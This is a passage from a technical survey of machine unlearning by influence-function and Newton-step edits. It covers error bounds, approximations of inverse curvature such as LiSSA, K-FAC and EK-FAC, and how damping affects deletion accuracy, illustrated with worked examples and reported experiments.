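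On the other four datasets in the main comparison, which covered images, emails and sounds, the influence step also typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version largely matched the group Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins then varied the conditions that determine leverage. As they shrank a sentiment dataset, the influence estimates became less accurate. On a dataset of dog and fish photographs with more features than examples, the estimates became accurate only under strong weight decay. The leverage formula predicts both results. The rescaled estimates were better in both experiments, but they still had visible errors on some of the reduced sentiment datasets and on the sound dataset from the main comparison.

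They also tested a single harmful example, a test image of a truck or a car that they mislabeled and added to the training set. They then estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. The influence step tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled step came much closer. A developer who relied on the influence step to remove poisoned data could therefore leave much of the poison's effect in place.

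Rescaling corrects for each example's own curvature but not for curvature that the removed examples share. For k identical copies in linear regression, each with leverage h, the correct factor is 1/(1 − kh). Three copies with leverage 0.3 each need a factor of 10, but rescaling supplies only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. For the same reason, the bound that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove on the gap between the rescaled step and the Newton step is small only when different examples point in nearly unrelated directions. In a rough calculation for linear regression on n examples with d random Gaussian features, their bound allows up to about n/√d removals, while a 2019 guarantee by Giordano and colleagues for the influence step allows about n/d². With 100,000 examples and 1,000 features, the first limit is about 3,000 removals and the second is less than one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

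### A guarantee from local curvature

Older guarantees for the Newton step require a lower limit on the curvature everywhere the retrained weights might lie. The ten-example model has no such limit over all possible weights, because its curvature shrinks towards zero as w grows. Weight decay provides one, but the values of λ that work well for prediction are small, and Koh and colleagues' bound divides by the cube of the smallest curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) calculate that for logistic regression with λ around d/n, a typical choice for good predictions, the older bounds grow in proportion to k²n/d². Collecting more data therefore makes the guarantee worse, even though the actual error shrinks.

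One theorem bounds the distance to the retrained model using only information about the loss around the edit. Suppose the retain-set curvature is at least μ in every direction within a distance r of the weights produced by the Newton step s. Suppose also that, at every point along the step, the change in the retain-set Hessian H_R from its starting value, multiplied by s, has length at most c. If c/μ is smaller than r, the retain-set loss has a minimum within c/μ of the edited weights. When the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model.

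Under these conditions, the gradient residual is at most c. Along any straight line away from the edited parameters, the slope of the loss therefore starts no lower than −c, and it rises by at least μ per unit of distance. The loss is increasing beyond a distance of c/μ, so its minimum lies within that distance.

For the ten-example model, the retain-set curvature drops from 1.75 to 1.464 along the Newton step. Multiplying the drop by the step length of 0.857 gives c ≈ 0.245. The curvature stays at or above μ = 1.307 within r = 0.25 of the edited weight, so c/μ ≈ 0.19. Because this is smaller than r, the theorem places the retrained weight within 0.19 of the edited weight. The true error is about a third of this bound, but the bound can be computed from only the edited model and the retained data, and it holds without weight decay.

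### How the error scales

Rubinstein and Hopkins use the theorem to work out how the errors depend on the numbers of training examples (n), weights (d) and removals (k). The table gives their rates for k examples chosen at random, with values for n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 10. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the values are orders of magnitude.

| Quantity | Rate | Value |
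|---|---|---|
| Length of the Newton step | √(kd)/n | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Distance from the Newton edit to the retrained weights | kd/n² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Distance between the Newton and influence edits | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The errors are easier to interpret as fractions of the step's length. The influence and Newton edits differ by a fraction (k + d)/n of the step. The d/n part is the average leverage, and the k/n part is the share of the data removed, which takes away roughly the same share of the curvature. The Newton edit's error is a fraction √(kd)/n of the step. With the numbers in the table, the influence step is off by about 0.01 per cent of its length and the Newton step by about 0.003 per cent. A developer with this much data and so few weights loses almost no accuracy by using the influence step.

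The ratio of the gap to the Newton error is √(k/d) + √(d/k), where k is the number of removals and d is the number of weights. The ratio has its minimum of 2 when k = d and grows as k/d moves away from 1 in either direction. For a single removal with d = 100, it is about 10.

If someone picks the k examples to maximize the error, the Newton error rises to (k² + kd)/n² and the gap becomes (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n². The Newton step is still clearly better when k is well below d. Once k is much larger than d, k²/n² dominates both expressions, and the rates no longer show that the Newton step is better.

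The proofs cover logistic regression without weight decay, on independent Gaussian features, with k and d much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 in the example above. Real features are rarely Gaussian. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random removals still hold when k and d are a constant fraction of n. For removals chosen to do harm, they expect the Newton error to include another term, k²d^1.5/n³. For networks, whose loss is not convex, the theorem shows only that some local minimum lies near the edited weights, and retraining may not find it.

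Their experiments go somewhat beyond the proofs. One used 65,536 simulated examples with 512 features, so d was twice √n, and another used film reviews represented by features from a fixed language model. In both, they removed random examples and retrained. The Newton step and the rescaled step multiplied by n/(n − k) were both much more accurate than the influence step, especially for large removals. Without that factor, which makes up for the curvature lost by removing the whole group, the rescaled step fell well short.

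### When only part of the retained data is available

All these edits use the curvature of the full retained dataset, which a developer may no longer have or may not be allowed to read. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) study unlearning with only the full-data weights, the forget set and a random sample of the retained data. Their main method, for least squares, is a Newton step that estimates H_R by computing the Hessian on the sample and scaling it up to the size of the retain set. It doesn't need the sampled examples' targets, because the least-squares Hessian doesn't depend on them.

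With the complete retain set, this step would be exact. With a sample of q examples, its distance from the retrained weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

φΔ√(d/q).

If φ is the forget set's share of the training data and Δ is the distance between the weights that best fit the forget data and those that best fit the retained data, the edit has to move the weights by roughly φΔ. A Hessian estimated from q examples has a relative error of about √(d/q). A small sample is therefore enough for removing a few ordinary examples, but removing a large and unusual group requires a larger one.

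Xie and colleagues also prove that the rate is "minimax optimal", meaning that no method with the same three inputs can achieve a better one in the worst case. Their lower bound applies to the distance from the weights that best describe the population behind the retained data. Up to a constant, it is √(d/n_R) + φΔ√(d/q), where n_R is the size of the retain set. The first term is the error that retraining itself makes because its data are finite, and the second is the error added by seeing only a sample. The proof assumes that at least half the data remain, that φΔ is at most 1, and that d is small compared with both √n and q.

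One simulation had 20,000 retained examples, 1,000 to remove, 50 weights and Δ = 2, and the method used 2,000 of the retained examples. Ignoring constants, sampling adds an error of about 0.015, compared with about 0.05 for retraining itself and about 0.16 for a model fitted to the sample alone. In the simulations, the edited weights were about as accurate as the retrained ones and more accurate than those fitted to the sample alone. When φΔ exceeds 1, the edit can do worse than an ordinary fit to the sample. A modified version, which also fits the sampled examples' targets, limits the extra error from sampling to about √(d/q).

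Xie and colleagues aim to correct models distorted by outliers, and they don't require the edited model to hide what was removed. In a test on Yelp reviews, they predicted star ratings from the counts of 1,500 words and removed the 38,569 shortest and longest reviews, almost a quarter of the training data. The edit used a tenth of the 129,144 retained reviews, and the edited model's prediction error on new reviews closely matched that of a retrained model. The edit took 0.25 seconds and retraining took 0.44, so for a model of this size the main benefit is that the developer needs access to less data.

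## Computing the inverse curvature

Both one-step edits need an inverse-curvature product, which is a gradient multiplied by the inverse of H or H_R. A developer can compute it exactly for a model with a few thousand weights, but with billions of weights the curvature matrix is far too large to store, so the developer has to approximate the product. Sun and Valaee (2026) point out in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* that this approximation adds a second error to the one the edit makes even with exact curvature.

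### Exact solutions

The most accurate method forms the whole matrix H and factorizes it, usually into a triangular matrix times its transpose. Solving Hs = g_F for the step s then takes two substitutions. Like inversion, factorization takes on the order of d³ operations, so it suits linear models with up to roughly ten thousand weights.

Beyond that size, computing the inverse curvature can take longer than retraining. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* reports a test on a digit classifier with 21,840 weights, whose Hessian took up 1.78 gigabytes. The researchers removed a fifth of the training examples, one at a time. The Newton steps took 5,810 seconds, about eight times as long as retraining for the same requests. The influence steps took 191 seconds, but both methods first needed about eight hours of preparation.

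Sun and Valaee offer another exact solution for models with many weights and few examples. It applies to networks that behave like their own linear approximation throughout training. With weight decay, removing data from such a network moves the weights only along combinations of the training examples' output gradients, so the method solves for one coefficient per example and output. With 1,000 examples and ten outputs, the matrix is at most 10,000 × 10,000, even if the network has a billion weights. The full-data model already determines the removed examples' coefficients, so a larger forget set means a smaller system. The method doesn't suit large datasets or networks whose internal features change much during training.

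### Hessian-vector products and conjugate gradient

Other methods use Hessian-vector products and never form the Hessian itself. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. To compute it, a program takes the dot product of the gradient with v, which gives a single number, and then differentiates that number with respect to the weights. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients and needs memory for only a few vectors of length d.

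Conjugate gradient solves Hs = g_F with these products. At each iteration it computes the remaining error, g_F − Hs, and moves s in a direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it finishes within d iterations, and it often gets close much sooner, unless the largest and smallest curvatures differ enormously. But each iteration needs a pass over the whole dataset. Small random batches would take less computation, but their noise disrupts the relationship between successive directions. Conjugate gradient also assumes positive curvature in every direction. It therefore suits convex models for which H is too large to factorize but the developer can still read the whole dataset many times.

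With an iterative solver, the influence step loses its computational advantage over the Newton step. Neither step needs a stored inverse, and the developer can compute the Newton step by leaving the forget set out of the Hessian-vector products. One solve covers the whole forget set, because the solver works on the sum of its gradients.

### Truncated series

Koh and Liang found it faster in practice to use LiSSA, a method that works with small batches. It extends a familiar series for numbers, 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, to matrices:

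H⁻¹v = α[v + (I − αH)v + (I − αH)²v + …].

α times the largest curvature must stay below 1. For the four measurements, H = 4, and α = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.036 + …, which approaches 1/4. Each further term takes one Hessian-vector product, which can use a fresh random batch. LiSSA averages several runs to reduce the noise.

The series can need thousands of terms, so it is tempting to stop early. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping early acts like damping. In a direction with curvature σ, the first J terms add up to

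[1 − (1 − ασ)^J]/σ ≈ 1/(σ + 1/(αJ)).

The truncated series thus behaves as if someone had added 1/(αJ) to every curvature. With α = 0.01 and J = 1,000, this damping is 0.1, which hardly matters in a direction with curvature 50. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the correct multiplier is 100 but the series gives about 9.5, so the edit moves less than a tenth of the correct distance. Getting within 1 per cent in that direction would take about 46,000 terms. LiSSA therefore suits models with too much data for conjugate gradient, provided the developer can run it until the low-curvature directions converge.

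### The Gauss-Newton matrix

If the loss has negative curvature in some direction, the series diverges because each term in that direction is larger than the last. Even an exact inverse would be misleading there. Suppose a model with one weight w outputs w² and has loss ½(w² − y)², and training has stopped at w = 1 with y = 4. The second derivative is 6w² − 2y = −2, so dividing a gradient by it reverses the direction of the edit.

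The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this by treating the outputs as linear in the weights. It is

G = Σ JᵀCJ,

where the sum runs over the examples, J contains the rates at which the outputs change with the weights, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the one-weight model, J = 2w and C = 1, so G = 4. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, which means G has no negative eigenvalues.

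G omits one term of the Hessian, the curvature of the network itself multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. If y were 1 instead of 4, the model would fit perfectly, the slope would be zero, and the Hessian and G would both equal 4. For linear and logistic regression, G always equals the Hessian. G is the standard choice for networks, but it has as many entries as the Hessian, so developers either combine it with an iterative solver or compress it.

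### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Ignoring biases, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million weights. Its curvature matrix has the square of that many entries, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, which would fill 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces this matrix with two of size 4,096 × 4,096, which together have 33.6 million entries and fill 134 megabytes. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only for their multilayer perceptron layers.

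The compression relies on the form of a layer's gradient. Let a be the vector of inputs to the layer and b the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is bᵢaⱼ. For common losses, each entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average product of two such gradients,

average of (bᵢaⱼ)(bₖaₗ),

when the program draws the labels from the model's own predictions. Using the real training labels gives a different matrix with less favourable properties.

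K-FAC makes two approximations. It sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero, which allows the developer to invert each layer separately. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs and output gradients vary independently, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

(average of bᵢbₖ) × (average of aⱼaₗ).

The program then needs only the matrix A, the average of aaᵀ, and the matrix S, the average of bbᵀ. To apply the inverse to a gradient, it arranges the layer's part of the gradient as a matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Inverting the two factors takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ for the full matrix. Because A and S are averages, the program has to divide the result by the number of examples to match a summed loss.

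The independence assumption can make the edit the wrong length. Suppose a layer has one weight, and a and b both equal 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest. The average of a²b² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of b², both of which are 2, and gets 4. This is half the correct curvature, so the edit is twice as long as it should be.

EK-FAC corrects such errors in four steps:

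1. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pair, one from A and one from S, defines a direction in the layer's weight space.
2. Express the sampled gradients in these directions and average the square of each component. These averages replace K-FAC's eigenvalues, which are products of one eigenvalue of A and one of S.
3. To apply the inverse, express the gradient V in the same directions and divide each component by its new eigenvalue plus any damping.
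4. Convert the result back to the original weights.

In the one-weight example, the second step measures the correct value of 8. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, EK-FAC stores 16.8 million eigenvalues and the eigenvectors, or 50.3 million numbers in total. It still uses K-FAC's directions, so it can't represent curvature along directions that don't split into an input part and an output part.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function, which changes how much an example's loss counts while keeping the model close to its old weights and predictions. The result therefore doesn't show that either method matches retraining. EK-FAC suits developers who handle many deletion requests for a large network, because they can reuse the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

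### A diagonal or the identity

A diagonal approximation stores one curvature per weight, 16.8 million numbers for the same layer, and divides each component of the gradient by it. It is accurate only if the weights affect the loss almost independently. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. For the gradient (1, 1), the exact step is about 0.53 in each weight, while the diagonal gives 1. For the gradient (1, −1), the exact step is 10 and −10, while the diagonal gives 1 and −1. Wang and colleagues note that popular optimizers such as Adam use diagonals because more precise curvature is rarely worth the extra computation in noisy training. Unlike an optimizer, a one-step edit cannot correct a poor step with later ones.

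Replacing the inverse curvature with the identity matrix leaves an edit that uses only the gradient. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) defend this substitution in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* with experiments on finding mislabelled examples, selecting fine-tuning data and resisting adversarial attacks. These tasks require scores for examples rather than edited weights. For a weight edit, the identity matrix is suitable only when computing any curvature is impractical and the developer has another way to set the step length.

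### Which approximation loses the most accuracy

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) compared the approximations on networks small enough for an exact Hessian. They trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting they retrained 5,000 models, using 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the training set. They then measured the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on test images.

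More accurate curvature approximations generally gave better rankings. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each of the four approximations contributes to the total drop in score from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for eight-layer networks trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The negative figure means the score rose slightly.

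| Approximation | Share of curvature error, % (10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs) | Share of lost LDS, % (10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian → Gauss-Newton | 4 / 3 / 0 | 72 / 19 / 5 |
| Dropping links between layers | 7 / 13 / 8 | 13 / 26 / 47 |
| Using EK-FAC within layers | 30 / 27 / 51 | −2 / 30 / 9 |
| EK-FAC → K-FAC | 60 / 58 / 41 | 18 / 24 / 39 |

Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the loss in LDS to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. Their results support the claim about error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounted for more than 46 per cent of the lost LDS. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the links between layers lowered LDS more than that step did. The Gauss-Newton substitution was harmful early in training and nearly harmless later, as expected if its error shrinks when the model fits the data. The differences between methods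 narrowed with longer training and grew with depth.

These results favour EK-FAC over K-FAC for a well-trained network, since the extra eigenvalues take little extra computation. However, the results come from very small networks, and Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded every direction whose curvature was below 10⁻⁴ in magnitude.

### Low-curvature directions

Wang and colleagues found that directions with little curvature can matter a lot. On two image datasets, they used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to restrict influence estimates to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. As LiSSA ran, the high-curvature directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as the others converged, so stopping early loses useful information.

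The ASTRA algorithm speeds up convergence in low-curvature directions by combining the series with EK-FAC. Each iteration computes the remaining error with a Gauss-Newton-vector product on a small batch, multiplies that error by the EK-FAC inverse, and uses the result to correct the step. With a suitable step size, the first iteration gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later iterations remove EK-FAC's errors. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

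Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on tabular data, images and a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model. For GPT-2, they fine-tuned 1,000 models as a reference. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC relies on additional assumptions. EK-FAC's influence estimates there had an LDS of 0.25, compared with 0.6 for ASTRA averaged over several trained models. For a single large deletion, a more accurate step may be worth a few hundred extra iterations.

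### Ranking examples and setting the step length

Like the rank correlations of Koh and colleagues, the LDS depends only on rank order, so it can be high even when every edit has the wrong length. The LDS scores from Hong and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues are therefore only indirect evidence about unlearning.

One more Hessian-vector product can correct an error that affects all directions equally. For an approximate step s, the best multiple of s on the quadratic approximation is

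c = (s·g_F)/(s·Hs),

with H_R in place of H for the Newton step. If s is twice as long as it should be, c is ½. No single multiple can correct a step that is too long in some directions and too short in others.

Hong and colleagues also measured how well each approximate inverse solved Hs = v, where v is a training gradient, by dividing the squared length of Hs − v by that of v. Unlike the LDS, this error depends on the step's length, but it can be small even when the step is badly wrong in low-curvature directions. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 0.01 and the gradient is (1, 0.1), so the exact step is (0.01, 10). A step of (0.01, 0) has a relative squared error of only about 1 per cent, yet it leaves out nearly all the movement. This may help explain why a small share of the curvature error could account for a large share of the lost LDS.

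### Reusing earlier work or avoiding the Hessian

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* does the curvature computation before any deletion request. Despite its name, the method uses Hessian-vector products. Leaving an example out of a training batch shifts the weights by that example's contribution to the update. Each later update with learning rate η multiplies the shift by approximately I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of that batch's average loss. For each example, the developer tracks these shifts through the saved training history and stores their sum as a vector. To delete an example, the developer adds its vector to the weights.

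The researchers tested this against retraining with the same initialization. After removing 30 per cent of the data from a logistic regression, the edited weights were a distance of 0.210 from the retrained ones, compared with 0.247 for both the influence and Newton steps. For the digit classifier with 21,840 weights, the distance was 0.90. In a separate test that removed 20 per cent of the data and added the noise needed for certified removal, the classifier's test accuracy was 2.25 points lower than after retraining, compared with 10.25 points lower for the Newton step and 11 for the influence step.

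The edits took 0.0268 seconds in total for the classifier, a reported speed-up of 25,821 times over retraining. Preparing the vectors took another 534 seconds, about three quarters of the retraining time that the speed-up implies. Storage also limits the method, since a million examples and a billion weights would require storing 10¹⁵ numbers.

Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, reuse the direction of an earlier deletion. After removing example z with a step δ, they remove a similar example x by adding

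δ(ρ + 1)/(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between the two examples' features and q is z's gradient multiplied by δ. This cut the time per deletion from 169.54 to 2.07 milliseconds, an 82-fold speed-up. They measured it on a linear regression with eight features, though, for which an exact Newton step is also very cheap.

A more serious problem is that the derivation uses the Hessian of the whole dataset, instead of the curvature of x alone, to predict how x's gradient changes after the first deletion. This adds an extra δ, which is where the 1 in ρ + 1 comes from. If x is identical to z and q is small, the second step should be about δ, but the formula gives nearly 2δ. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula repeats the first deletion. The correlation also doesn't depend on the targets, so two examples with the same features and opposite errors get steps in the same direction when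 the steps should be opposite.

The reported weight drift is measured from standard influence edits, not from retrained models. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, this drift grew from 0.51 after five deletions to 23.9 after 50. For a direct comparison with retraining, Thakur and colleagues report a "tug-of-war" score, which compares accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and is higher for closer models. On CIFAR-10 images, the score fell from 0.918 after five deletions to 0.597 after 50.

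Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, avoid the Hessian by treating deletion as learning a new example with the opposite gradient. The inverse Hessian cancels when they work out which gradient the new example needs, but it would still determine how far the weights move when the model learns that example. They replace this movement with a single gradient step,

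w + η(g_F − g_R).

At an exact minimum, g_R = −g_F, so this is the gradient-only edit with a step size of 2η. The method also adds a penalty to the original training that keeps individual gradients small, so that no single example causes a very large edit.

Liu and colleagues removed a random 5 per cent of the training data from two image classifiers, each trained separately on two datasets. Unlearning took 10 to 19 seconds, compared with 414 to 822 for retraining, and test accuracy differed from the retrained models' by 0.09 to 1.31 percentage points. They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. In three of the four cases, its success rate on the removed data differed from the rate for retrained models by 2.5 to 5.2 points. In the fourth, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap was 20.1 points, even though test accuracy differed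 by only 0.42 points.

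## Choosing the damping

The influence and Newton steps both divide the gradient by the curvature in each direction. This is safe in a convex model with enough weight decay, where every curvature is well above zero. In a trained neural network, most curvatures are close to zero and some are negative, so the undamped steps are very large in some directions and point the wrong way in others. The usual remedy, damping, adds a positive number γ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix.

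### Flat and negative directions

Networks have flat directions partly because different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a model outputs the product of its two weights, u and v, and has the loss ½(uv − y)². With y = 6, it fits perfectly at u = 2 and v = 3, at u = 1 and v = 6, and everywhere else on the curve uv = 6. The loss is constant along this curve, so the Hessian at (2, 3) has an eigenvalue of 0. Its other eigenvalue is 13. If y is 5 instead and training stops early at (2, 3), the eigenvalues are about 13.9 and −0.9.

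Real networks have many such directions. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) computed the Hessian of a small image classifier and found many eigenvalues at or near zero. The number of non-zero eigenvalues dropped quickly as training converged. They also estimated the eigenvalues of a Llama-2 language model fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of questions and answers that GPT-4 made up. Most were close to zero and some were negative. Memory limits forced them to use batches of eight examples. The weights don't minimise the loss on any one batch, so some of the negative curvature may come from the sampling.

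*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) concludes that classical influence functions are ill-defined for such networks. In practice, the estimates are unstable without damping, especially at checkpoints from the middle of training.

### What γ does in each direction

Take one eigenvector of H_R, with eigenvalue σ, and let g be the component of g_F along it. The matrix H_R + γI multiplies anything in this direction by σ + γ, so its inverse divides by the same number. The damped Newton step therefore moves the weights by

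g/(σ + γ).

In a direction with positive curvature σ and gradient component g, the damped step is g/(σ + γ), which is a fraction σ/(σ + γ) of the undamped step. Damping hardly changes the step where the curvature is far above γ, and halves it where the curvature equals γ. Where the curvature is far below γ, the step is about g/γ, which is the gradient-only edit with τ = 1/γ.

Suppose a model has two directions, a steep one with eigenvalue 10 and gradient component 1, and a flat one with eigenvalue 0.001 and gradient component 0.01.

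| γ | Step in the steep direction | Step in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The undamped step of 10 would be correct if the loss stayed quadratic over that distance. But if the Hessian can change by K = 0.01 per unit of distance, the earlier bound of (K/2)‖s‖² allows a leftover gradient of up to 0.5, fifty times the gradient the step was meant to remove from the flat direction. Too little damping can wreck a model this way. At γ = 0.1, the bound falls to about 0.0001.

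However, damping also leaves a gradient. Because (H_R + γI)s = g_F, the quadratic approximation predicts that its length is γ‖s‖, or 0.014 at γ = 0.1. Although this gradient is small, the weights are still 9.9 away from the predicted minimum in the flat direction. A full step would lower the retain-set loss by g²/(2σ), which is 0.05 in each direction. At γ = 0.1, the edit achieves almost all of this reduction in the steep direction but only 2 per cent of it in the flat one. At γ = 10, it covers half the distance to the minimum in the steep direction and a ten-thousandth in the flat one, so most of the forget set's influence stays in the model.

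Heavy damping most weakens the unlearning of unusual data, because few other examples add curvature in the directions that data affects. If a feature of a linear model appears only in the forget set, as in Guo and colleagues' privacy example, all the retain-set curvature for that feature's weight comes from weight decay. Retraining would set the weight to zero, but if that curvature is 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the damped edit removes only an eleventh of the weight.

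When an eigenvalue is negative, a little damping can be worse than none. With σ = −0.05 and g = 0.01, the undamped step is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Raising γ to 0.049 makes the step −10, and raising it to 0.051 makes it +10. The step becomes reasonable only when γ is well above 0.05.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a damping term large enough to make every σ + γ positive, and compares it to weight decay. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, any positive γ is enough to make the matrix positive definite and limit the step's length to at most ‖g_F‖/γ.

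### Damping as a penalty on distance

The damped Newton step exactly minimises a slightly different objective. Add a penalty on the squared length of the step to the quadratic approximation of the retain-set loss:

g_R·s + ½ sᵀH_R s + (γ/2)‖s‖².

The slope is g_R + H_R s + γs, which is zero at s = −(H_R + γI)⁻¹g_R. Damping is therefore equivalent to penalising distance from the old weights, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains.

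Weight decay also adds a constant to the diagonal, but it pulls the weights towards zero and is part of the training loss, so it also applies when the model is retrained. Damping pulls the weights towards the full-data model, which retraining from scratch never uses. In the example with four measurements, the curvature is constant, so damping only adds error. With γ = 1, the Newton step gives 4 − 6/(3 + 1) = 2.5 instead of the correct 2.

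Minimising ‖H_R s + g_R‖² + γ‖s‖² gives a different step from damping, although Bui and colleagues describe damping as the solution to that problem. In the flat direction of the example, with γ = 0.001, the minimisation gives a step of 0.01, while damping gives a step of 5.

Bae and colleagues measured the trade-off on a network trained on a tenth of the MNIST digit images. They removed one example at a time and compared the outputs of models trained with and without the penalty. More damping made the iterative solver more accurate, and it improved the linear approximation by keeping the weights closer to their original values. It also widened the gap between the penalised and unpenalised solutions. An influence estimate can therefore closely match the proximal Bregman response function, which includes the penalty, without closely matching the retrained model.

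Methods that avoid the Hessian may still require choosing a damping strength. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence from how losses vary together across weights sampled near the trained model. The same distance penalty keeps the samples nearby, and Kreer, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous account of how strong it should be.

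### A test with too little damping

Bui and colleagues tested damped Newton steps on a network with 20,728 weights, trained on the 60,000 clothing images of FashionMNIST. They removed a random 80 per cent of the images in one test and one of the ten classes in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| | Random 80%: removed / retained / test images | One class: removed / retained / test images |
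|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 85.4 / 87.4 / 84.9 | 0.0 / 91.2 / 81.3 |
| Newton step, γ = 0.001 | 8.5 / 8.8 / 8.9 | 0.5 / 10.1 / 9.3 |
| Newton step, pseudo-inverse | 9.7 / 9.8 / 9.5 | 1.4 / 8.9 / 8.4 |
| Cubic-regularized step | 86.1 / 86.4 / 85.2 | 1.4 / 88.7 / 79.2 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so the step with γ = 0.001 destroyed the classifier. Its score of 0.5 per cent on the removed class would look like excellent forgetting if it were the only measurement. The class test is also more informative for the cubic-regularized step, because on the randomly removed images even the unedited model scored within 3.5 points of the retrained one.

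The lengths of the steps explain the collapse. The damped step averaged 839, with a standard deviation of 743 across runs, and the pseudo-inverse step averaged 3,709. The cubic-regularized step averaged 0.36. The 2026 paper assigns these lengths to the class test, but *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, reports the same numbers in its discussion of random removal.

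The step length of 839 at γ = 0.001 is also a clue to the cause. If the Hessian had no negative eigenvalues, the retain-set gradient must have had a norm of at least 0.84. If the norm was smaller, some eigenvalue must have been between −0.002 and 0, almost cancelling γ. In that case, using a Gauss-Newton matrix with the same γ would have kept the step much shorter.

Bui and colleagues ran the damped step only at γ = 0.001, so these results don't show that damping fails in general. In their appendices, they vary the settings of their own methods and the learning rate of gradient descent, but not the damped baseline's γ. The cubic-regularized step is itself a damped Newton step with a much larger γ.

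### Setting γ from the length of the step

The cubic rule, which Nesterov and Polyak introduced for optimization in 2006, uses the fact that a quadratic approximation gets less reliable with distance. If the Hessian changes by at most K per unit of distance, the retain-set loss after a step s is at most its quadratic approximation plus (K/6)‖s‖³. Minimising this upper limit gives

s = −(H_R + γI)⁻¹g_R, with γ = (K/2)‖s‖.

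At s = 0 the limit equals the current loss, so the limit's minimum cannot be higher than the current loss. With a valid K, the step therefore never increases the retain-set loss.

The step depends on γ and γ depends on the step, so the program has to search for a value that satisfies both equations:

1. Find the smallest eigenvalue of H_R and start with γ just large enough to make every σ + γ positive.
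2. Compute the damped step and compare its length with 2γ/K.
3. If the step is longer, raise γ and try again until the two lengths agree.

Raising γ shortens the step and increases 2γ/K, so the step's length can equal 2γ/K at only one value of γ. In the example with two directions, K = 1 gives γ ≈ 0.08 and steps of 0.099 and 0.12 along them. With K = 0.01, γ is about 0.0066 and the steps are 0.10 and 1.3. A hundredfold change in K changes γ only twelvefold. When flat directions dominate the step, γ grows roughly with the square root of K, so a bad guess for K matters less than an equally bad guess for γ.

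The rule also damps large removals more than small ones. In a flat direction, quadrupling the gradient only about doubles the step length, whereas it would quadruple the length of an undamped Newton step. This protects the model but can leave more of a large forget set's influence in place.

Bui and colleagues set K = 5 for FashionMNIST. With a step length of 0.36, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.9, about 900 times the value in their damped baseline. Their pseudocode relates γ to the step length differently and would give about 3.6. With either γ, an ordinary damped Newton step would have produced the same edit.

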